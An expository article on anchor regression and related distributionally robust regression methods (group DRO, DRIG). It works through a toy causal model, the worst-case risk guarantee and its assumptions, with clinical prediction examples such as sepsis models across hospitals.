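# Anchor regression and robustness limited by the shifts seen in training

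## Prediction when the data change: the background

Anchor regression is a method for fitting linear prediction models that must work on data unlike their training data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed it as a compromise between ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, and instrumental variables estimation, a standard way to measure a causal effect. It belongs to distributional robustness, the study of prediction when the distribution of the data changes between training and use. The method has a mathematical guarantee on its worst-case error, but only for changes that run in the same directions as those seen during training and stay below a strength the analyst chooses.

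A model fitted at one hospital can predict poorly at another where doctors treat patients differently. Suppose a model estimates intensive-care patients' risk of death partly from their dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) uses this example to distinguish a stable causal link from a correlation that depends on treatment policy. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere, but clinicians give them to severely ill patients, so high doses go together with high death rates in the records. A model fitted to one hospital's records therefore gives the dose a large positive weight, which is useful for prediction there. At a second hospital, where doctors prescribe the same drugs earlier and to milder cases, doses are higher although the patients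 are no sicker, so the model overestimates their risk of death.

Failures of this general sort are common in practice. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not; random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside studies and found a value of 0.65, with results at single sites from 0.54 to 0.72. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*,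 list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the lower scores. An antibiotic order, like a vasopressor dose, reflects what a clinician already suspects, and ordering habits differ between hospitals.

The loss in performance can also depend on the direction of the move. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, trained the same neural network separately on intensive-care records from Boston and from Amsterdam. The Amsterdam version scored 0.89 on Amsterdam data and 0.60 on Boston data, while the Boston version scored 0.83 on Boston data and 0.77 on Amsterdam data. Laboratory values that helped at one hospital helped less at the other, or even made predictions worse. The comparison does not isolate the vasopressor problem, because the records also differed: blood urea nitrogen, a common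 kidney test, was missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Real changes between hospitals have several causes, and the theory of anchor regression models only some of them.

One remedy is to refit the model at each new site. The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a different algorithm and lets each hospital tune it on local records. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for it at four health systems, but the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another. Tuning also requires data from the new hospital. Distributional robustness is the study of how well a model can do before anyone has collected such data.

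### A linear model of shifts

An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one experimental batch or one period of time. A *shift* is a change in the distribution. Reasoning exactly about shifts requires a model of how they arise, and the literature on anchor regression mostly uses a linear structural causal model. This model has one equation for each variable, which sets the variable equal to a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Each equation describes a mechanism and still holds when an outside disturbance changes another variable.

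Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy example:

H = ε_H

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

Here Y is the outcome and X is a predictor. The three ε terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. H is a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that influences both X and Y. In the hospital example, it would be the part of a patient's illness that is missing from the records. A is an *anchor*, an observed variable that nothing else in the model causes and whose variation produces the shifts seen in training. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and could represent two hospitals with different prescribing habits. The *causal coefficient* is the change in Y produced by a one-unit intervention on X. In this example it is 1.

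A *shift intervention* adds a fixed amount to a variable and lets the change run through the remaining equations. In the toy example, a test environment with a shift of size t replaces the second equation by X = t + H + ε_X and leaves the other two alone. The general model collects all the variables in one vector and reads

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + v,

where the matrix B holds the causal weights and the vector v is the shift. In training, v is a linear function of the anchor. At test time v can be something else, and it may act on the predictors, on the outcome or on the hidden confounder.

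The *risk* of a linear predictor with coefficients b is its expected squared error, E[(Y − Xᵀb)²], where Xᵀb is the weighted sum of the predictors. *Ordinary least squares* (OLS) picks the b with the smallest average squared error on the training data. With a single predictor, variables of mean zero, and unlimited data, this b is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. In the toy example it is 5/3, or about 1.67. The excess over 1 comes from the confounder H, because when X is one unit above its average, H is on average a third of a unit above its own, and each unit of H adds 2 to Y. As long as H and X keep this relationship, including the excess improves predictions.

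*Instrumental variables* (IV) estimation removes the excess. It uses only the variation in the predictors that comes from an outside variable, here A:

b_IV = Cov(A, Y) / Cov(A, X).

When A goes from −1 to +1, X and Y both rise by 2 on average, and the ratio of these changes, 1, is the causal coefficient. The calculation is valid only if A affects Y solely through X and has no link to H. These conditions are strict, because two hospitals with different prescribing habits, for example, will often admit different patients too, and then the hospital label is not a valid instrument.

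### Worst-case risk

If the test distribution could be anything at all, no training method could promise anything about it. A guarantee therefore starts from a set 𝓕 of distributions that the analyst wants to be safe against, the *robustness set*. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, where the training environments are the ten and the set of interest includes every other country in the world. *Worst-case risk* is the largest risk over the set, and robust prediction looks for the coefficients that make it as small as possible:

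min_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

The subscript F means that the expectation is taken over the distribution F. Different choices of 𝓕 give many familiar methods. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, there is nothing to maximize over and the solution is OLS. If 𝓕 contains distributions that add independent measurement error of limited variance to each predictor, the solution is ridge regression, which is OLS with a penalty on large coefficients. If 𝓕 contains the distributions produced by every intervention on the predictors, however strong, the solution is the vector of causal coefficients.

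The last result is less obvious than the others, but a short calculation explains it. Write the outcome as Y = Xᵀβ + ξ, where β holds the causal coefficients and ξ is everything else that affects Y, including the hidden confounder. The prediction error is then Xᵀ(β − b) + ξ. Suppose that a shift moves the predictors by a fixed vector v and leaves ξ alone, and that all variables have mean zero without the shift. The risk becomes

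R₀(b) + (vᵀ(β − b))²,

where R₀(b) is the risk with no shift at all. The second term grows with the square of the shift. If v can be arbitrarily long and point in any direction, that term has no upper limit unless b equals β, so only the causal coefficients keep the worst case finite. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a general version with hidden confounders present. For linear predictors, the causal solution is the unique minimizer when the interventions create unbounded variation in every direction of the predictor space.

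They also show that a single environment can be enough to give the causal coefficients the lowest worst-case risk, if the predictors in that environment are independent of the hidden confounder, as they would be if a trial assigned doses at random. The causal coefficients have the same risk in every environment, equal to the variance of ξ. No prediction rule can have a lower risk than that in the randomized environment, so none can have a lower worst-case risk.

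These results rest on the observation that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the causes. Bühlmann traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Bühlmann's own formulation requires that the environments neither act directly on the outcome nor change the mechanism that leads from the predictors to the outcome.

### Why neither extreme is satisfactory

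In the toy example, the formula above gives a risk of (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²t² when the test environment shifts X by t. The table lists this risk for OLS, the causal coefficient and a value in between.

| Shift t | OLS (b = 5/3) | In between (b = 1.4) | Causal (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 3.88 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 5 |
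| 5 | 14.33 | 7.72 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.67 | 19.72 | 5 |

OLS has the lowest error of the three on data like the training data, but its error grows without limit as the shift increases. At ten times the training shift, it is about thirteen times what it was in training. The causal coefficient's error does not grow with the shift, but on ordinary data it is 36% higher than that of OLS, because the causal coefficient ignores the information in the predictor about the hidden confounder. Someone who expects test environments to differ from training by a factor of two or so has little reason to accept that extra error for protection against a factor of ten. For shifts between about 1.3 and 2.8 times the training shift, the intermediate coefficient has a lower error than both OLS and the causal coefficient.

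The causal coefficient is worst-case optimal only for interventions on the predictors, and it can do worse than OLS under other shifts. Suppose the new hospital admits sicker patients, so that the shift acts on H instead of X. In the toy example, a shift of size s in H adds (3 − b)²s² to the risk, which is 4s² for the causal coefficient and about 1.8s² for OLS. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a second example in which the causal coefficient does worse than OLS at every size of shift in the hidden confounder.

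A compromise is optimal for a particular set of shifts, and its advantage over the causal coefficient depends on the test shifts staying inside that set. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor that minimizes the worst-case error over one set of interventions on the predictors has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's on any subset of it. They also prove that the same predictor can do worse than the causal function if the true set extends beyond the assumed one, even when everything is linear. For example, the error in the middle column of the table passes 5 at a shift of about 2.8 and continues to rise.

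Anchor regression takes a middle course of this kind by adding to OLS a penalty on prediction errors that vary with the anchor. The analyst does not have to specify the set of shifts, because the variation in the training data determines its directions and scale. Relying on this variation also limits the method. The training hospitals may have differed in how freely they prescribed but hardly at all in which patients they admitted, or they may have differed in both but by less than the next hospital will.

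### Proxy objectives and intended targets

The same difficulty arises when a system predicts or pursues a stand-in for what its designer wants. The *intended target* is the quantity or goal that the designer wants the system to predict or pursue. A *proxy objective* is a substitute that agrees with the intended target on the training data but may differ from it elsewhere. Designers use proxies because the target is often expensive or impossible to record. Wong and colleagues mention, as another possible reason for the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model, that it was compared against outcome labels that were not clinical. Such labels are at best a substitute for the intended target, which was sepsis in the patient.

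In that case a careful audit of the training data might have exposed the gap between label and illness. A proxy that matches the target throughout training is harder to deal with. Suppose the staff at every training hospital recorded a diagnosis of sepsis exactly when the patient had it. A model of the recorded diagnosis and a model of the illness would then have identical training errors, and more data from those hospitals would not separate them, though data from a new hospital with different recording habits would. The diagnosis and the illness may still nearly match if recording habits change only a little, but after a large change a model can keep predicting the record accurately while its predictions of the illness become useless.

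What do anchor regression's guarantee and others of its type cover when the test shifts are larger than the training shifts, or are in directions in which the training data did not vary? And if a proxy objective has matched the intended target under every shift seen so far, does any such guarantee extend to the target itself once a larger shift makes the two differ?

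## The anchor regression estimator and its guarantee

OLS gives every squared prediction error the same weight. Anchor regression splits the error into a part that varies with the anchor and a part that does not, and weights the two differently. Call the prediction error Y − Xᵀb the *residual* r, and let all variables have mean zero. The operator P_A replaces a variable by its best linear prediction from the anchor. If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A r is the average residual at the patient's hospital, and r − P_A r is the patient's deviation from that average. For a strength parameter γ ≥ 0, Rothenhäusler and colleagues define the anchor regression coefficients b(γ) as the vector b that minimizes

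E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²],

where E averages over the training distribution. For data from separate environments, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the same objective as

Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ_e w_e μ_e(b)².

Here w_e is the share of the data that comes from environment e, and σ_e²(b) and μ_e(b) are the variance and mean of the residual in that environment. Suppose a model's risk estimates are ten points too high at one hospital and ten points too low at another of the same size. Its average error is zero, but both mistakes add to the second sum. A larger γ gives such mistakes more weight relative to errors about individual patients.

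### From adjustment to instrumental variables

At γ = 0 the second term disappears, so the fit depends only on differences between patients at the same hospital. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor, or adjusting for it. At γ = 1 the method is OLS, because the two parts of the residual are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up to the total. As γ goes to infinity, the anchor-related error approaches its minimum and the fit approaches the IV solution. If several coefficient vectors remove that error completely, which can happen when there are fewer anchors than predictors, the limit is the one with the lowest training error.

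In the toy example from the previous section, where X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, the whole path has a simple formula. Within each of the two hospitals, X has variance 2 and its covariance with Y is 4, so the slope of Y on X is 2. Between the hospitals, the averages of X and Y are both +1 or both −1, so the slope is 1. The strength parameter sets how much the differences between hospitals count:

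b(γ) = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

This gives 2 at γ = 0, the OLS value of 5/3 at γ = 1, about 1.29 at γ = 5, and the causal coefficient of 1 as γ → ∞. The intermediate coefficient of 1.4 in the earlier table is b(3).

The distance between the two ends of the path depends on the confounding. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, show that without an anchor, OLS overshoots the causal coefficients by Cov(X)⁻¹Cov(X, H)δ, where δ is the direct effect of H on Y. Within one hospital of the toy example, this is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, which is the gap between b(0) and the causal coefficient. They also show that when a single confounder affects all p predictors with similar strength, the length of the excess vector shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. With hundreds of predictors, OLS can therefore come close to the causal coefficients without an anchor.

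Even a small excess of this kind can make predictions worse under a shift. If a one-unit increase in H raises each predictor by one unit, each coefficient is too large by about δ/p. When a shift raises all p predictors by one unit, these errors add up, and the prediction moves by about δ too much, however many predictors there are.

### Computing the fit

An analyst can compute b(γ) with ordinary regression software. Let Π be the sample version of P_A. The first step replaces the predictors and the outcome by

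X̃ = (Id − Π)X + √γ ΠX and Ỹ = (Id − Π)Y + √γ ΠY,

where Id leaves a variable unchanged, and the second step runs OLS of Ỹ on X̃. With hospital labels, the transformation keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital average and multiplies the averages by √γ. At γ = 5 it moves the hospitals 2.24 times as far apart as they were. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the result as artificially perturbed data. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals that the software prints for the second step are not valid.

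When there are more predictors than observations, anchor regression adds a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If the anchors are environment labels and the noise is Gaussian, the worst-case risk of this version exceeds the best achievable risk by at most a term of order s(log d + log q)/n_min, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients in the ideal solution, d the number of predictors, q the number of environments and n_min the number of observations in the smallest environment. The bound can therefore be loose even for a large data set if one environment, such as a hospital, has very few observations.

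Small environments also limit the penalty's effective strength. The average of n_e residuals contains sampling noise, so its square overestimates the squared true mean by σ_e²/n_e on average. The penalty therefore includes this noise, which the first term of the objective already counts. Londschien shows that when all environments have the same size n_e, raising γ without limit has the same effect as setting γ = n_e would if the means were known exactly. With ten patients per hospital, for example, the effective γ cannot exceed ten.

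Econometricians had used the same formula for decades. In the late 1950s, Theil and Nagar studied *k-class estimators* as a way to improve on IV. These estimators choose b to minimize

‖r‖² − κ‖(Id − Π)r‖²,

where ‖r‖² is the sum of squared residuals in the sample. Dividing the anchor regression objective by γ gives exactly this expression with κ = 1 − 1/γ, so OLS has κ = 0, the limit of IV has κ = 1, and γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out the connection. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, used it to prove that k-class estimators are optimal for prediction under interventions of bounded size, a property outside the purpose for which economists had introduced them.

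They also used the link in the other direction, to estimate causal coefficients. Their estimator, PULSE, is the coefficient vector with the smallest prediction error within a confidence region for the causal coefficients. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of competing methods, and it outperformed them in several settings, including some where the outside variable had only a weak effect on the predictors.

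### The worst-case guarantee

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues connects the penalty to shifts. In training, the anchor moves the system by v = MA. The *shift matrix* M contains one number for each pair of an anchor and a variable, which is the amount that a unit of the anchor adds to that variable's equation. The theorem states that for every coefficient vector b,

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²] = sup over v in C(γ) of E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

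E_v is the expectation when a shift v acts on the system, and the robustness set is

C(γ) = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}.

For matrices S and T, S ⪯ T means that uᵀSu ≤ uᵀTu for every vector u. The left side of the equation is the objective, which can be estimated from training data. The right side is the worst-case risk over shifts that may never have occurred. The two sides are equal for every b, so minimizing the objective also minimizes the worst-case risk.

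The proof starts by solving the system of equations. Since (X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + v, it follows that (X, Y, H) = (Id − B)⁻¹(ε + v). Every variable is thus a weighted sum of noise and shifts, and so is the residual:

Y − Xᵀb = wᵀ(ε + v).

Each entry of w is the total change in the residual when one variable is shifted by one unit, including the effects of that shift on other variables. In the toy example, w = (1 − b, 1, 3 − b) for shifts in X, Y and H. The last entry is 3 − b because a unit shift in H raises X by 1 and Y by 3, which changes the residual by 3 − b.

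Squaring this expression and averaging gives

E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)².

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the shift. The first term is the risk without any shift, and the second is the additional risk from the shift.

Both terms have a counterpart in the training data. There the shift is MA, so the residual is wᵀε + wᵀMA. The noise is unrelated to the anchor, so the projection P_A removes all of wᵀε and keeps all of wᵀMA. Hence E[(r − P_A r)²] is the risk without a shift, and

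E[(P_A r)²] = wᵀ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ w.

The analyst can estimate both without knowing B, M or the number of hidden variables.

For any shift in C(γ), the definition of the set then gives

(wᵀv)² = wᵀvvᵀw ≤ γ wᵀ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ w = γ·E[(P_A r)²].

The worst-case risk is therefore no higher than the objective. Londschien completes the argument by giving a shift that reaches this bound, v = Kw/√(wᵀKw) with K = γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ. This shift depends on w and therefore on b, so different models have different worst test environments.

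### Which shifts the robustness set contains

A shift v lies in C(γ) if, for every direction u,

(uᵀv)² ≤ γ·E[(uᵀMA)²].

Along each direction, the squared size of the test shift must be at most γ times the average squared size of the training shifts. The set of allowed test shifts is an ellipsoid, longer in directions where the training environments differed more. Multiplying γ by four doubles the ellipsoid's length in every direction without changing its shape. In a direction without any training variation, the bound is zero for every γ. The set therefore always lies within the span of M, which contains all combinations of the shifts that the anchors can produce.

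Two cases from Rothenhäusler and colleagues show how strict this last condition is. In both, the training shifts act on a predictor X₁ and a hidden confounder H. The first case has two anchors. Each unit of the first anchor adds 1 to X₁ and 2 to H, and each unit of the second adds 1 to X₁ alone. At γ = 1 the set is an ellipse in the plane of the two shifts, and any combination of the two shifts is inside it once γ is large enough. The second case has only the first anchor, so the set is a line segment on which the shift in H is twice the shift in X₁. A test environment that shifts X₁ by 1 and H by 2 is inside this set at γ = 1, but one that shifts only X₁, even by 0.01, is outside it at every γ, although both variables shifted in training.

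More anchors therefore cover a wider range of shifts, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues caution that anchors whose shifts will not recur at test time can make the predictions needlessly conservative.

The set can exclude a training environment because its bound depends on the average squared shift. Suppose one hospital supplies a tenth of the data and is the only one with a shift in some direction. The average squared shift in that direction is a tenth of the hospital's squared shift, so the set includes this hospital only if γ is at least 10. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend giving all environments equal weight when their sizes are very unequal. Londschien's variant replaces the average in the penalty with an average over the worst environments.

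The theorem also holds for random shifts, as when a new hospital's patients or policies vary from month to month. The condition becomes E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, so individual shifts may exceed the limit as long as their second moment stays within it.

### The guarantee in the toy example

In the toy example M has a 1 for X and zeros for Y and H, and A² is always 1. The robustness set therefore consists of shifts t in X with t² ≤ γ. The objective is

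(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

which is the risk formula from the previous section with γ in place of t². The table gives that risk for four values of γ.

| Method | Coefficient b | t = 0 | t² = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 103.0 |
| OLS (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 12.2 |
| IV, the causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

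For γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5 (about 2.24) times the training shift. At the largest of these shifts the risk is 4.43, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case risk over the same range. Compared with OLS, anchor regression has 0.80 higher risk when there is no shift and 1.01 lower risk at the largest shift.

The risk of b(γ) keeps rising as the shift t grows past √γ, the limit of the guarantee, but at first it stays below the causal coefficient's risk of 5. The two risks are equal when t² = 2γ + 2, so with γ = 5, b(γ) predicts better than the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.46. At a shift of 10, its risk is more than twice the causal coefficient's. The margin between √γ and √(2γ + 2) is specific to this example, and the theorem does not guarantee one in general.

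Choosing γ before the test shifts are known is a separate problem. If the data are Gaussian, anchor regression with a given γ also minimizes a particular quantile of the risk across values of the anchor.

### Anchors that are not valid instruments

The proof above does not require the anchor to be a valid instrument. The anchor may act directly on any or all of X, Y and H, as long as nothing else in the model causes it. A hospital label can therefore serve as an anchor even if hospitals differ in their patients as well as their prescribing habits. When the anchor acts directly on Y or H, the corresponding rows of M are nonzero, and the guarantee also covers shifts in those variables.

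In exchange, the analyst loses the causal interpretation. Suppose the anchor in the toy example acts on the confounder instead of the predictor, so that H = A + ε_H, X = H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. One hospital now admits sicker patients than the other, and both prescribe by the same rules. The hospitals' averages still differ by 2 for X, but they differ by 6 for Y. The IV formula gives 6/2 = 3, although the causal coefficient is still 1. For other values of γ, the anchor regression coefficient is (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 2 towards 3 as γ grows.

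For prediction under this type of shift, 3 is a much better coefficient than 1. If a test environment shifts H by s, the risk is

(3 − b)²(1 + s²) + (1 − b)² + 1.

The coefficient 3 has a risk of 5 for every s. The causal coefficient has a risk of 5 + 4s², which is 25 at s² = 5 and 405 at s = 10. OLS and anchor regression with γ = 5 have the same risks as in the table above, with s in place of t. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example of a shifted confounder, the causal coefficient always does worse than OLS. It also does worse than partialling out and anchor regression with γ = 5, whose error grows only slowly.

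Each guarantee holds only for its own kind of shift. Suppose the next hospital changes its prescribing policy but admits the same patients as before, so that X shifts by t and H does not. The coefficient 3 then adds 4t² to the risk, while the causal coefficient adds nothing. Anchor regression trained on hospitals that differ in their patients gives no protection against a new policy, and a higher γ increases the error under that policy.

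The training distributions do not identify which variables the anchor shifted. An anchor that adds 1 to X and 2 directly to Y produces exactly the same distribution of X, Y and A as one that adds 1 to H. This ambiguity does not affect the guarantee, since both shifts move the residual by 3 − b, but it matters a great deal for causal conclusions.

Protection against arbitrarily strong shifts in the seen directions is possible only if some coefficient vector removes the anchor-related error entirely. It must solve

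Cov(A, X) b = Cov(A, Y),

which is one equation for each anchor, with one unknown for each predictor. If there are no more anchors than predictors, and the anchors' effects on the predictors are linearly independent, a solution exists. With more anchors than predictors there is usually none, and the worst-case risk of every linear model then grows in proportion to γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the existence of a solution the *projectability condition*. It involves only covariances of observed variables, so an analyst can check it.

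When the condition holds, the limiting coefficients are also reproducible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that a second data set with the same B and M but different shifts along the seen directions gives the same limit, even if the noise covariance differs by a constant factor. OLS coefficients lack this property. If the hospitals in the original toy example lay twice as far apart, the OLS coefficient would fall from 1.67 to 1.33, while the limit would stay at 1.

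### Anchor stability

Sometimes b(γ) is the same for every γ, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues then call the coefficient vector *anchor stable*. Comparing the two ends of the path is enough to establish this, because if the same b minimizes both the part of the error that varies with the anchor and the part that does not, it also minimizes any weighted sum of the two.

Stability has consequences for prediction and, under further assumptions, for causal inference. In the setting of the main theorem, if the projectability condition holds and E[AAᵀ] is invertible (no anchor is a linear combination of the others), a stable coefficient vector has the same risk under all shifts in the span of M, however large. It is also the best linear predictor under each of those shifts.

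In a stronger, causal result, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that stable coefficients equal the total causal effects of the predictors on the outcome, and that no hidden variable confounds the two. This requires that the causal graph has no feedback loops and that each predictor has at least one anchor acting directly on it. It also requires a linear form of *faithfulness*, the assumption that a partial correlation is zero only when the structure of the graph makes it zero, not because effects happen to cancel.

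A change to the toy example shows why the proof needs faithfulness. Let the anchor also act directly on the outcome, so that Y = X + A + 2H + ε_Y. The slope within hospitals is still 2, and the slope between hospitals is now 2 as well. Every γ therefore gives b = 2, and the risk of this coefficient stays constant under shifts that move X and Y together as the anchor does. Yet the causal coefficient is 1, and H is still a confounder. The anchor's direct effect on Y raises the slope between hospitals by exactly as much as confounding raises the slope within them. An exact match of this kind is unlikely, but limited data can't distinguish it from an approximate one.

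In practice, an analyst compares the fit that adjusts for the anchor with the IV fit. Sampling error keeps the two from agreeing exactly, and a small sample or a weak anchor can hide a real difference. Finding no gap is therefore weak evidence of stability, though a clear gap is strong evidence against it. For this reason, Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect stability to be most useful for screening large numbers of possible effects.

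They tried such a screen on gene activity in 13 human tissues. For 200 randomly chosen target genes, they predicted activity in one tissue from the activity of almost 13,000 other genes. The anchors included the donors' sex, the genotyping platform and statistical summaries of unmeasured variation. They ranked each predictor gene by the smallest absolute value its coefficient took as γ went from 0 to 1. The top 20 genes in this ranking reappeared in other tissues more often than the top 20 from a lasso fit that adjusted for the anchors.

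This ranking checks only a weak form of stability, because γ went no higher than 1, the value that gives OLS. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also ranked the genes with γ going up to 16, and they separately examined how well the limiting coefficients replicate. They acknowledge that some of their anchors were not strictly external, because the anchor values came partly from the same data. The relationships were also weak. A lasso model explained an average of 37% of the variance in new samples from the same tissue, and in other tissues it did slightly worse than a constant prediction.

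### What each assumption does

Linearity makes it possible to extrapolate from small shifts to large ones. In a linear system, a shift v moves the residual by wᵀv, with the same w at every size of shift, so a shift three times as large adds nine times as much to the risk. In a nonlinear system, the effect of a shift can depend on where the variables already are, so the training shifts provide information about w only near the training data.

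The shifts must also be additive. The theorem does not cover a test environment that holds a variable at a fixed value or changes the strength of one variable's effect on another. If the severity of illness varies more at the new hospital, the term E[(wᵀε)²] changes, and the penalty does not account for this.

All mechanisms must stay the same between training and test. If B changed, the test residual would depend on a different w than the training residual does. A new hospital where a drug has a different effect on blood pressure violates this assumption, and no value of γ restores the guarantee. B can otherwise have almost any structure, including feedback loops, as long as Id − B is invertible, so that the equations have a single solution.

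The remaining assumptions concern the noise. It must have mean zero and be independent of the test shift, so that the cross term in the risk vanishes. In training, it must also be unrelated to the anchor, so that P_A separates the shift from the noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assumed that the noise and the anchor are independent, but Londschien shows that zero correlation is enough, because the projection is linear and removes anything uncorrelated with the anchor.

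The weaker condition allows hospitals to differ in how noisy their data are. The theorem's worst-case value then uses the average noise over all training environments. A hospital whose patients are much harder to predict than the rest can therefore have an actual risk above that value, even if its shift lies well inside the robustness set.

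## Methods that change the shape of the protected set

When data come from separate environments, anchor regression's ellipsoid takes its shape from the average Σ_e w_e δ_e δ_eᵀ, where δ_e is the shift in environment e and w_e is its share of the data. A rare shift has little effect on this average, and a change in variance has none. If doses at one hospital vary more than elsewhere but have the same average, δ_e is zero and anchor regression treats the hospital as unshifted. Several other methods use similar data but protect a set with a different shape.

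### Training on the worst environment

The most direct way to avoid averaging is to minimize the largest error. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) needs labelled data from several environments but no causal model. It chooses b to minimize

max_e R_e(b), where R_e(b) = E[(Y − Xᵀb)² | environment e].

The robustness set of group distributionally robust optimization contains every mixture of the training distributions. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it never exceeds the risk of the worst group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes training as a search over these weights that emphasizes the groups with higher loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to patients grouped by the combination of medical tests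 they had, because the sizes of these groups may shift as clinical practice changes.

Group DRO protects against mixtures of the training hospitals. No mixture is more extreme than the most extreme hospital in it, and group DRO has no parameter that enlarges the set. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) conclude in *Causality-oriented robustness* that group DRO cannot protect against test shifts larger than those in training.

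Group DRO is also sensitive to noise. The risk in an environment is μ_e(b)² + σ_e²(b), the squared mean of the residual plus its variance. Londschien points out that this risk can be high because of a strong shift or because outcomes are hard to predict. Group DRO can therefore give most of its weight to a hospital where no linear model predicts patients' outcomes well, and little to one with a large shift.

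### DRIG: using changes in variance

Shen and colleagues propose *Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients* (DRIG), which uses differences in variance as well as in averages. They combine the noise and the shift in environment e into one random disturbance η_e with second-moment matrix S_e = E[η_e η_eᵀ]. The components of η_e may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. The residual is again a weighted sum of disturbances, wᵀη_e, so the risk in environment e is wᵀS_e w.

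DRIG needs labelled data from at least two environments. One of them must be a *reference environment*, numbered 0, with S_0 ⪯ S_e for every e, so that no combination of disturbances is larger there than elsewhere. Untreated cells in a laboratory experiment are a natural candidate. An analyst can check the condition, because it is equivalent to the same inequality between the second-moment matrices of the observed predictors and outcome. DRIG then minimizes

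R_0(b) + γ Σ_e w_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b)).

At γ = 0 the method is OLS on the reference environment only, and at γ = 1 it is OLS on all the data. As γ goes to infinity, the fitted coefficients approach the causal ones if the disturbances vary enough across the predictors and do not act directly on the outcome or the hidden confounders.

Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all test disturbances η with

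E[ηηᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S_0).

The calculation is the same as for anchor regression. The objective equals wᵀKw, where K is the matrix on the right, and no disturbance in the set can produce a higher risk. If the environments differ only in their averages and the reference has no shift, S_e − S_0 is δ_e δ_eᵀ and the objective is identical to anchor regression's.

A change to the toy example shows what the variances add. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have the same average dose, but the second changes its policy from month to month, so its shift in X has mean 0 and variance 2. The average residual is zero at both hospitals for every b, so anchor regression has nothing to penalize and gives the OLS coefficient of 5/3 at every γ. An analyst who compared the two ends of its path would see no change, although the causal coefficient is 1. DRIG penalizes the difference in risk between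 the hospitals, which is 2(1 − b)². The second hospital has half the weight, so the penalty is γ(1 − b)², and DRIG gives the same coefficients as anchor regression does in the original example.

Second moments depend on where zero is set. In the original example, the two hospitals shift X by +1 and −1, so their second moments are identical and DRIG would not distinguish between them. In the first version of the paper, Shen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reference environment's averages from all the data, which turns the two shifts into 0 and 2.

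With only two environments, anchor regression can protect against at most a two-dimensional set of disturbances, however many variables there are. DRIG can protect against disturbances in every direction if the second environment has larger disturbances in all of them. But it does not protect against shifts in directions where no training environment had a shift in mean or variance. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows this for shifts in the predictors.

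The most restrictive requirement is having a reference environment. If doses vary more at one hospital and severity of illness varies more at another, neither hospital can serve as the reference for the other. Shen and colleagues extend the guarantee to some cases of this kind, for example when one group of environments is clearly more strongly disturbed than another.

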